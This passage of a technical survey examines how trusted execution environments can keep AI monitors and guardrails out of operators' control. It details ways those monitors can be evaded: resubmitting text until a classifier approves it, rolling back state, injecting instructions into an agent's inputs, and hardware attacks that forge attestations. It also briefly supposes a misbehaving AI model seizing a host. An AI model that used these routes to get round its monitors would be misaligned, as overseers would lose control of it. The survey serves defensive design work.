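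Gloria Z, who wrote the post as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how much this matters using the "strict threshold" of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's proposed treaty. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, does 10¹⁹ a second. A hidden 1% does 10¹⁷ a second and reaches the threshold in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which the post rounds to 100. GPUs rarely sustain their quoted speed, and at 40% of it the hidden work would take about 290 days. To rule out a hidden run that reaches the threshold in a year at full speed, an auditor would have to account for all but 0.3% of the data centre's capacity.

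How much an unmonitored VM matters depends on who receives its output, since some recipients want the monitor there. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), as revised in 2026, describes a service that summarises unread messages in enclaves so that Meta can't read them. The phone app verifies the enclave's attestation before it sends anything and refuses to connect if a check fails, so an unattested VM in the same data centre gets no messages. The user still has to trust the app, which Meta also writes.

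An operator could still try to send a particular person's requests to a compromised machine, or an auditor's test requests to an especially well-behaved one. To prevent this, WhatsApp sends requests through a relay that another company runs, which hides the sender's IP address from Meta. Anonymous credentials show that a request comes from a genuine app without identifying the user.

Checks by the recipient don't help when the recipient wants to avoid the monitor. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon, for example, will accept an unsigned answer. The designer then has to give the monitored enclave something that other programs on the server lack. Gloria Z recommends that a model's owner encrypt the weights and release the key only after verifying the attestation, so that a second VM couldn't run the model. If the model is an agent, a bank or code repository could reject any of its commands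 that lack a signature from the monitor's enclave. But keys don't restrict an operator who already has a copy of the weights or is training a new model.

A network gateway covers more cases. In a scheme that Gloria Z describes, all traffic passes through the gateway encrypted, and the auditor picks packets at random. The operator has to show that each selected packet belongs to a declared workload, and a confidential VM repeats the computation. This applies the earlier sampling method to everything that leaves the building instead of to records the operator chose to keep. A training run may send out nothing for months, so a gateway could miss it.

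The remaining option is to measure the computation itself. Power use and network traffic differ between training and inference, and counters on the chip record how much work it has done. An auditor can also demand a quick calculation using weights that a GPU supposedly holds in memory. A GPU that holds something else can't answer in time. An operator hiding a workload would have to keep all these signals consistent with its false declaration.

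No one has settled on a design for this, and Gloria Z counts it among the hardest open problems. Power or network readings may not be precise enough to reveal a missing 1%. Counters on the chip may be more precise, but they can reveal the private data in a computation. According to Meta, NVIDIA's confidential mode locks the GPU's performance counters for that reason. An auditor may therefore have to choose between keeping a GPU's work confidential and getting some of the evidence about its use. None of these methods covers chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

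### False and missing inputs

A monitor that sees every request can still receive a false version of it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives an exact test for whether this matters. The test compares a program split between an enclave and the host with a reference version that runs entirely in the enclave. The split program has "relative integrity" if the host can't make it do anything that the reference version couldn't also do with the same trusted inputs.

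For example, an enclave holds a table with the keys 11, 22, 33 and 44 and the values 1 to 4. To save the enclave a search, the host suggests where to find key 33. If the enclave doesn't check the suggestion, the host can point to the first row and make it answer 1 instead of 3. The reference never gives that answer, so the program fails the test. The repaired program checks that the suggested row contains 33, and searches the table itself if not. Dongol proves in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the repaired C code gives the same answers as the reference whatever the host suggests.

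The same repair works for a published flaw in sample code for encrypted connections. The enclave had let the host specify which memory held a session's keys, so the host could substitute its own key. In the repaired version, the host passes only a session number, which the enclave looks up in its own table. In all the split programs that Dongol proves secure, the enclave either checks a value from the host against data the host can't modify or doesn't use the value.

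A monitor can follow this rule for its settings and session records, but it has nothing to check a user's message against, so the message needs protection from the moment the user sends it. In WhatsApp's design, the phone encrypts the request to a key that only the enclave holds, so the host can't change it. The phone also sends the earlier conversation with each request, so the enclave doesn't need a copy from the host.

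This arrangement assumes that the user wants the enclave to have the whole conversation. A user seeking dangerous information could leave out earlier questions. A misuse monitor would therefore have to keep its own record of past messages, which creates the problem of old state described below. Numbering the messages would reveal a gap within a conversation, but it would not reveal a conversation that the host never passed on.

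The host can also give an enclave the wrong time, which could make expired software look valid. Meta's enclaves get an authenticated time over the network when they start, then count forward with a processor timer that the host can't influence. They compare the result with the time on the user's phone and use the later of the two.

### Delay and shutdown

Meta names denial of service as the main attack still open to a malicious hypervisor on AMD's confidential VMs. The hypervisor decides when an enclave runs, and cryptography can't force it to run one. Relative integrity doesn't guarantee availability, because a program that refuses every request can still satisfy it. Dongol proves availability separately for some of the programs.

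The designer has to choose what happens to the model's output when no verdict arrives. A system that fails closed withholds the output, so an operator who stops the monitor also stops the service and loses the income from it. But an intruder on the host can cause an outage in the same way, which may be unacceptable if a hospital depends on the service.

A system that fails open releases the output if the monitor hasn't responded within a time limit. This suits an honest operator whose monitor sometimes crashes. It gives very little protection against a dishonest operator, because delaying the monitor has the same effect as switching it off. A compromise is to fail closed for an agent's commands and fail open for ordinary text, with a check afterwards. Whichever policy is chosen, something outside the host has to enforce it, such as a payment service that rejects commands without a current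 signature.

Expiry dates can make clients reject an enclave when its host withholds updates. Meta publishes a signed list of revoked software every three hours, and each signature expires after 24 hours. If the host holds back new lists, clients stop accepting the enclave within a day. A monitor could similarly sign a statement every minute confirming that it is still running. An auditor would notice missing statements but couldn't tell whether sabotage or a power cut had caused the gap.

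A host that can stop a monitor can also restart it and submit the same text again. Suppose a classifier blocks a harmful text 90% of the time and its verdict varies randomly between runs. A host that submits the text 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting at least one approval. The enclave can limit this by recording each attempt before it judges the text, but only if the record survives a restart.

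### Restarts and old state

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so a monitor that needs to keep a count or other state across restarts has to save it on the host's disk. Encryption and signatures keep the host from reading or changing the file, but not from restoring an older copy.

Dongol's example is a device that produces one-time passwords from a counter. If the counter is in ordinary storage, the host can restore an earlier copy and get the same password twice. If a monitor limits a company to 1,000 questions about its users' conversations, restoring an old counter could allow another 1,000. Dongol keeps the counter's version number in a replay-protected memory block, a small storage area designed to prevent such a rollback. The proof then covers a device that runs indefinitely, including its restarts.

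A monitor on a server without such storage could send its latest log hash to the auditor and fetch it when it restarts, but then it couldn't restart while the auditor was unreachable. Meta avoids the problem by having its enclaves save nothing between requests, but a monitor that looks for misuse over several days has to save data between them.

The host can also run a computation and discard the record of it. Dongol analyses a published attack on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its programs in SGX enclaves. The host could simulate a confidential payment and learn whether the sender had enough money, without recording the payment. Secret Network deployed a remedy in which the enclave reveals the outcome only when it has proof that the transaction was published. An enclave that answers questions about private conversations similarly needs to withhold each answer until the question appears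 in a public log. Otherwise a company could ask a question, read the answer and discard the record of that run.

Neither relative integrity nor an older test, relative security, which compares what the two versions leak, catches this flaw. The reference can reveal the outcome of a recorded payment in one run and leave a payment unrecorded in another, so the simulation matches some reference run on what each test checks. Dongol therefore defines a stricter property, relative robustness, which requires the same runs of the reference to reproduce both the leak and the recorded effects. No reference run does both here. The deployed remedy was also incomplete as of a 2024 report, because the host could still change the stored balance before the simulation. The enclave has to verify its starting state as well as the publication.

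Attestations can be out of date too. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review Private Processing before its launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, found that the phone contributed no random number to the attestation, so anyone who compromised an enclave once could keep its keys and pose as it from then on. Meta now includes a random number from each connection in the attestation. Its software also expires, the basic VM image after weeks and the models after months.

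### Settings and files outside the measurement

The same review found several ways to change an enclave's behaviour without changing its measurement. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the system in February 2025, with access to the source code and running machines. They assumed Meta's own staff might attack it, which is close to how an auditor would view an untrusted operator.

Trail of Bits reported 28 issues in WhatsApp's Private Inference, eight of them high-severity. According to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fully resolved 16 before launch, partly resolved four, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were all of low or informational severity. The table gives the eight high-severity findings and Meta's response.

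| Missing guarantee | Response |
|---|---|
| The measurement left out settings from the host that could change which code ran | The enclave accepts only safe characters and rejects known dangerous settings |
| The measurement left out the host's description of the virtual hardware, which could expose protected memory | A new bootloader verifies the description, and tampering changes the measurement |
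| Clients believed the firmware's own report of its security patches | Clients check the patch level in AMD's signed certificate |
| Attestations had no proof of freshness | Each one includes a random number from the connection |
| Clients did not enforce the categories in the public software log | Clients accept a program only from the category for its role |
| Language-model servers did not verify the GPU's attestation | The VM checks it at start-up and shuts down if it fails |
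| Clients accepted processors outside Meta's control | Partly resolved: Meta publishes the identities of authorised machines |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the VM image from source code | Partly resolved: Meta automated its builds and records where each image came from |

The first two are the clearest measurement gaps, because the enclave would have passed attestation while running or acting on something no auditor had approved. Trail of Bits concludes that an enclave must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as hostile. It also recommends testing with malicious inputs, which could have caught many of the 28 issues.

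A monitor's settings matter as much as its code. A classifier that blocks any text scoring above 0.5 out of 1 will block nothing if someone raises the threshold to 1. If the threshold is in a separate file, changing it doesn't change the program's hash. Meta now publishes hashes of its software, its prompts, and the thresholds for its integrity checks.

In Meta's current design, measured code loads the remaining files. It checks each file's hash against the expected value and against a proof that the hash is in the public log, and it adds the proof to every attestation. One channel for files from the host closes before the first request arrives. Another stays open for files that need regular updates, such as the list of revoked software, and the enclave checks each of these files before using it.

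Two models that behave differently could also share a hash. Gloria Z warns that this could happen if the hashing scheme doesn't fix the order of the weights, or hashes them before a later step converts them to lower precision. Hess and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem in Private Processing, where hashes of some files ignored how the files were arranged. The weight files were also in a format that can contain program code, so a file that reviewers thought of as data could have changed what the enclave did. Meta has fixed both problems.

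The models and prompts stay private, so outside researchers can see only their hashes. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) includes a low-severity finding that the check on private files may fail silently, and Meta had not resolved it when the review ended. Checks at start-up also can't show whether an attacker has since taken over the operating system inside the VM. Meta has removed unneeded services and drivers to make such a takeover harder.

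### Correct code that untrusted text can steer

An enclave can run the approved code on genuine, complete data and still do what an attacker wants if a language model inside it obeys instructions in the text it reads. Classifier errors are one form of this problem. For agents, Dongol uses the same kind of comparison as for split programs, but the reference is an agent with the same plan and monitor whose model reads untrusted text as data and never obeys it.

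Let T be the trusted inputs in a run, such as the user's request, and TE the ordered list of those inputs and the agent's actions. If two runs have the same T but different TEs, something other than the user's wishes has changed what the agent did. Relative integrity then requires the reference to have runs that produce each TE, though it may read different untrusted text in those runs.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice tells the agent to also pay Mallory £1,000, and the agent does so, it fails the test, because the reference makes only one payment. It also fails if the invoice's text makes it delete Bob's email. But it passes if the text makes it pay Mallory instead of Bob, because an invoice with Mallory's name in the payee field would have had the same result. In that case, the fault is in the plan, which should have checked the payee.

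The same reasoning suggests that a classifier should output a hash of the text along with its verdict. If it outputs only "allow", a text that manipulates the classifier into approving it passes the test, because the reference also outputs "allow" for harmless texts. With the hash included, the manipulation fails the test, because a classifier that ignored the embedded instructions would have blocked that particular text.

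Dongol's main theorem for agents covers a monitor that removes every tool an injected instruction could call, before or as the agent reads its first untrusted text. If no later trusted input restores those tools, the agent has relative integrity and relative robustness. The proof holds for every plan in Dongol's model, however readily the language model follows injected instructions, so it doesn't depend on training the language model to resist them.

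In Dongol's examples, agents that lost their tools only after reading an email failed all the tests, because an injected instruction could take effect before the tools were removed. Removing tools also keeps the agent from using them for its own work. For example, a banking agent that can't make payments after reading a bill can't pay the bill. Letting it pay only the user's known billers preserves more of the service, but an injection could still make it pay one of them twice.

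Some decisions shouldn't be left to the model. In Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard accounts with a prompt and a secret code, a single 18-character message got past the defences of 43 accounts. Dongol selected these accounts as examples, so they don't show how often the message works. The model had to decide whether a visitor knew the code, and it accepted the message even though it contained none of the codes. The remedy is to let the model extract the code from a message and have ordinary software compare it with the right one. A monitor should likewise use ordinary software to check approvals and signatures.

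The paper models published attacks in simplified form, and its proofs assume that the plan, the monitor and the enclave's code are correct. The proofs don't cover side channels, in which timing or memory use reveals secrets. The theorem also requires the plan to exist before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover an agent that decides what to do next from a web page it has just read.

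## What is lost when the hardware protection fails?

Every design so far, including the ones Dongol proves correct, relies on the processor to keep the host out of the enclave. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least ten attacks that break this protection on Intel or AMD server processors. Some only let the attacker read an enclave's secrets. Others let the attacker change an enclave's memory, or produce a valid attestation for a program that runs with no protection.

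### Side channels

Side channels arise because an enclave shares caches and other parts of the processor with the host. The host can sometimes tell which parts of the enclave's memory are in use, although it can't decrypt them. The attacker needs control of the host's software, which every operator has, but doesn't need physical access. The enclave loses its secrecy, but it still runs the right code and its attestations remain true.

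Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, recovered users' prompts from language models running in Intel TDX. All three Xeon processors they tested, from successive generations, were affected. The leak comes from the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens by looking up words in a table. The tokenizer runs on the CPU before the model starts, so a confidential GPU doesn't prevent the leak.

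Intel's threat model excludes leaks through side channels such as memory access patterns. AMD takes the same position for SEV-SNP and advises developers to write constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory access pattern is the same for any text. They report an acceptable slowdown with the full 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3.2, because running the model still takes most of the time. They also suggest that a program inside the VM could watch for the unusual memory activity that their attack causes.

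Leaks through memory access patterns affect some monitors more than others. A classifier has to tokenize the text it judges, and the memory it reads while doing so can depend on the text, which can expose a private conversation. A Freivalds check multiplies and adds every number in the same order whatever the values are, so its memory access pattern should reveal little about its secret vector s.

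### Flaws that a host can exploit from software

Several attacks published in 2026 also run entirely in software but let the host change what happens inside an AMD confidential VM. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the StackWarp flaw lets a host run its own code in the VM without reading the VM's memory. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany used it to recover a 2048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature. A monitor that signs its verdicts holds a similar key, so tampering with the VM can also expose that key.

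AMD rated StackWarp medium severity and released microcode updates in July and October 2025. The attack needs hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, and the researchers advise operators to consider disabling hyperthreading for VMs with high integrity requirements. An auditor who distrusts the operator would want the attestation to show whether it is disabled.

A group at ETH Zurich attacked the separate security processor that sets up SEV-SNP. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) gained read and write access to a VM's memory and forged attestation reports, and Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time. The group followed it with *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) and *Staleus* (XCA, 2026). *Staleus* gives the host read and write access to a VM that has passed full attestation.

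XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the group's latest attack, which also allows reading, tampering and forged attestations. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. An operator who owns the server controls both.

AMD takes responsibility for fixing these flaws, but the fixes take time to reach servers. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026), AMD gave 12 August as the date of one firmware update for Mior and planned to send server makers another in December, a month after the attack became public. Customers then have to get a new BIOS from their server's manufacturer.

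### Physical access to the memory

An attacker who can open a server can attach a device to its memory. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made a smaller device that takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed, which makes it harder to notice. It costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

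The table includes two slightly older attacks, Battering RAM (The Hacker News, 2025) and WireTap. Intel discusses both in a statement. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Affected TEEs | Cost of the device | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | – | Secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | $50 | Ability to corrupt or replay protected memory |
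| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secrets, including Intel attestation keys |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $200 | Ability to make an enclave use old data; on TDX, full control and forged attestations |

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks are out of scope for their TEEs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation. Both companies also consider DDRop out of scope. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise excludes physical attacks and side channels for its confidential GPUs.

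Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode probably doesn't stop DDRop, because its integrity code has no counter to reveal old data.

This weakness is a tradeoff for the larger protected memory in current processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says no microcode update can change the encryption hardware. A rule engine that needs 5 MB gets the weaker protection without benefiting from the extra capacity.

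### Stolen attestation keys

Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign SGX and TDX reports for programs running outside any enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's checks while running a language-model service without protection, by presenting the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own.

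An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to vouch for a fake monitor on a different server, the one under audit in a data centre. Guards at the data centre wouldn't prevent this, because the key is extracted elsewhere. The relying party therefore has to check which processor signed the report, as well as whether Intel made that processor.

A stolen key does more damage when enclaves share it. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its programs in SGX, gave every participating enclave the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained the key by attacking one enclave, which exposed the whole network's private data. A company running hundreds of monitors should give each one its own key.

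Vendors can respond to a key theft by changing how their attestation services rate the affected chips. In March 2026, a researcher claimed to have extracted an SGX key from Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost PC processors. Intel (2026) replied that the problem affects only that family and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and not TDX. It promised that its service would refer to a security advisory when responding to attestation requests from these chips. This protects only relying parties who check the advisory and refuse the chip.

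The vendors' keys are a larger risk. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA run the certificate authorities that certify their chips, and they generate the keys and put them on the chips. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce a valid report for any measurement without having the chip. NVIDIA also says its system doesn't protect against a compromised administrator of the service that checks attestations or releases keys.

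### What each kind of monitor loses

An attacker who can change an enclave's memory can defeat any monitor or checker running in it, because the verdict no longer depends on the approved code. Forging attestations has much the same effect on a remote auditor, who can't tell the real monitor from a program that approves everything. An attacker who can only read the memory does less damage, and how much depends on what the code has to keep secret.

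| Trusted code | What an attacker gains by reading its memory | How a designer can limit the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine with public rules and no keys | Only the text it is judging | Nothing further needed if the operator may see the text |
| Freivalds checker with a stored s | The means to pass off any wrong matrix product | Draw s only after the GPU's answer is in protected memory |
| Sampled re-execution | The next selections, if they come from a stored seed | Draw new random numbers after the host commits to its records |
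| Attested guardrail | The signing key, and so the power to approve anything | Replace keys often and publish each signature in a log |
| Scoped monitoring | The conversations, and the key to the stored ones | Use a new key for each period and delete old ones |

Few rule engines belong in the first row. If the verdict travels through the host, the recipient needs a signature to know that it is genuine, so the engine must hold a signing key that could be stolen. A rule engine can do without a key only if it controls the output directly, for example from a separate machine on the only cable out of the server.

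Some losses also last longer than others. A Freivalds checker can recover from a leak by choosing a new s, although the auditor has to recheck results produced while the old one was exposed. An attacker who steals a signing key can backdate approvals, but a public log would reveal this because the false signatures wouldn't appear in it at the claimed times. In scoped monitoring, replacing the key can't make a conversation private again once someone has read it, and a single decryption key may open months of stored logs.

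DDRop adds a problem for monitors that keep a count or a log. An attacker who makes the memory return old data could undo the latest change to the count or log while the monitor is running, without restarting it and restoring an old file.

### Intruders, employees and states

A remote intruder can use only the software attacks. The same is true of a misbehaving AI model that has taken over the host, unless it persuades a person to help. In these cases the operator is usually honest, and will install updates, switch off hyperthreading if necessary and investigate strange behaviour. An up-to-date TEE is therefore a serious obstacle to both, although new flaws have appeared every few months. Gloria Z expects AI's hacking skill to help attackers but also to speed up repairs.

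A dishonest employee of a cloud company may be able to reach the machine. The DDRop attack requires both control of the server's software and brief physical access, and a company can give the two to different people. Cameras and locked cages deter an employee, who has to avoid being noticed by colleagues. They do much less against a company that wants to deceive its auditor, because the company controls the cameras.

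A state that owns the building can spend as long as it likes attacking the hardware, and nobody inside has the authority to stop it. It may also be able to pressure a chip maker to provide a signing key or a hidden weakness. Gloria Z considers physical key extraction relatively easy in a dispute over an international treaty, and thinks secret cooperation from vendors may not be far-fetched when national security is at stake. A TEE alone gives an auditor little assurance against such an opponent.

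### Patches, guarded sites and several vendors

Gloria Z recommends that auditors treat older firmware versions as insecure as soon as a fix exists. With Mior, a strict auditor would have had to reject affected servers for at least a month, because part of the fix wasn't ready when the attack became public. If the monitored service fails closed, it has to stop during that time or move to other hardware. An auditor could accept the risk for a chatbot's filter but not for a monitor that controls an agent's payments.

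More detailed attestation doesn't help when the processor fails. *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, records a hash of every input that enters an enclave, so that a user can detect unexpected data that might corrupt the program after launch. Recording the hashes slowed the training of a small GPT-2 model by 0.47%. But the design assumes a correct processor and doesn't cover side channels or physical attacks. It also requires the verifier to know all the inputs, and an auditor of private conversations doesn't know them.

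The available remedy for physical attacks is to control where the hardware is. Intel advises relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and says that the platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding location checks or lists of approved processors. A list also stops an attacker from using a key stolen from an unlisted server, as long as the relying party rejects every processor that isn't on the list.

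A treaty inspector could go further by installing the checker's machine in a sealed room that both sides guard. The host would send it data over a cable but could not access its memory. This arrangement suits sampled re-execution better than a guardrail that has to approve every answer from thousands of GPUs.

An auditor could also require approval from two checkers on processors from different vendors. If each has a 10% chance of being compromised in a year and the failures are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 1%. This arrangement is worse for privacy, because if both checkers read the conversations, the chance that at least one leaks them rises from 10% to 19%.

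Hardware from different vendors may not fail independently, though. TEE.fail and DDRop both affect Intel and AMD, whose memory encryption has the same basic weaknesses. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are also American companies, and Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable in a treaty. Combining their hardware would do little to reassure a government that fears American pressure on all three.

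### Can an auditor trust the chip makers?

Gloria Z calls hardware auditability the biggest problem for TEEs in AI governance, and the vendors' control of keys the hardest part of the design to accept. A buyer can compile published software and compare its hash, but can't do the same with a chip, whose design and manufacture are mostly secret. Even if an inspector is let into the factory, everyone else still has to trust the inspector. Song objects to enclaves for the same reason, since customers have to trust the vendor's keys and firmware.

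Gloria Z is nevertheless optimistic about TEEs, arguing that complex systems always have bugs, so a long list of attacks doesn't prove the approach is hopeless, and that companies selling private AI services have a commercial reason to fix the bugs. The record since 2025 supports this view for software flaws, which AMD has patched, but less so for physical attacks, which vendors exclude from their promises and can't fix on existing chips. Chuang and colleagues say more research is needed to protect large memories without these weaknesses.

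TEEs also add much less overhead than the main alternative, zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs need no trusted chip, but Gloria Z puts their slowdown at several orders of magnitude, and even the faster system that Song measured adds far more overhead than a GPU's confidential mode does. A proof also shows only that a computation was correct, so it can't stop operators from reading conversations that their own machines process.

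Without a TEE, an administrator can use ordinary tools to switch off a monitor and leave no trace that an outsider could check. Doing this to a monitor in a TEE requires an unpatched flaw or a device inside the server, and probably the silence of several colleagues. Having to buy a $200 device won't deter a company that stands to gain millions, but having to keep the tampering secret might. The value of a TEE therefore depends heavily on whether anyone independent can watch the hardware.

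Open chip designs could reduce how much users must trust chip vendors. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for the small security block that stores a chip's keys and checks its firmware. Gloria Z cites Chromebooks as an example of commercial products that already use such designs. Outside experts could review how the block creates keys and signs measurements, but not the rest of the processor, where most of the attacks in this section took place. They also couldn't confirm that the factory built what the design specifies.

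Another idea is to derive a chip's key from tiny physical differences that arise during manufacture, using a physically unclonable function. The vendor then wouldn't need to generate the key or hold a copy of it. Someone would still have to record which keys belong to genuine chips, and a dishonest registrar could add a false key. Rival governments could keep the register jointly and accept a new chip only when all of them had signed its entry.
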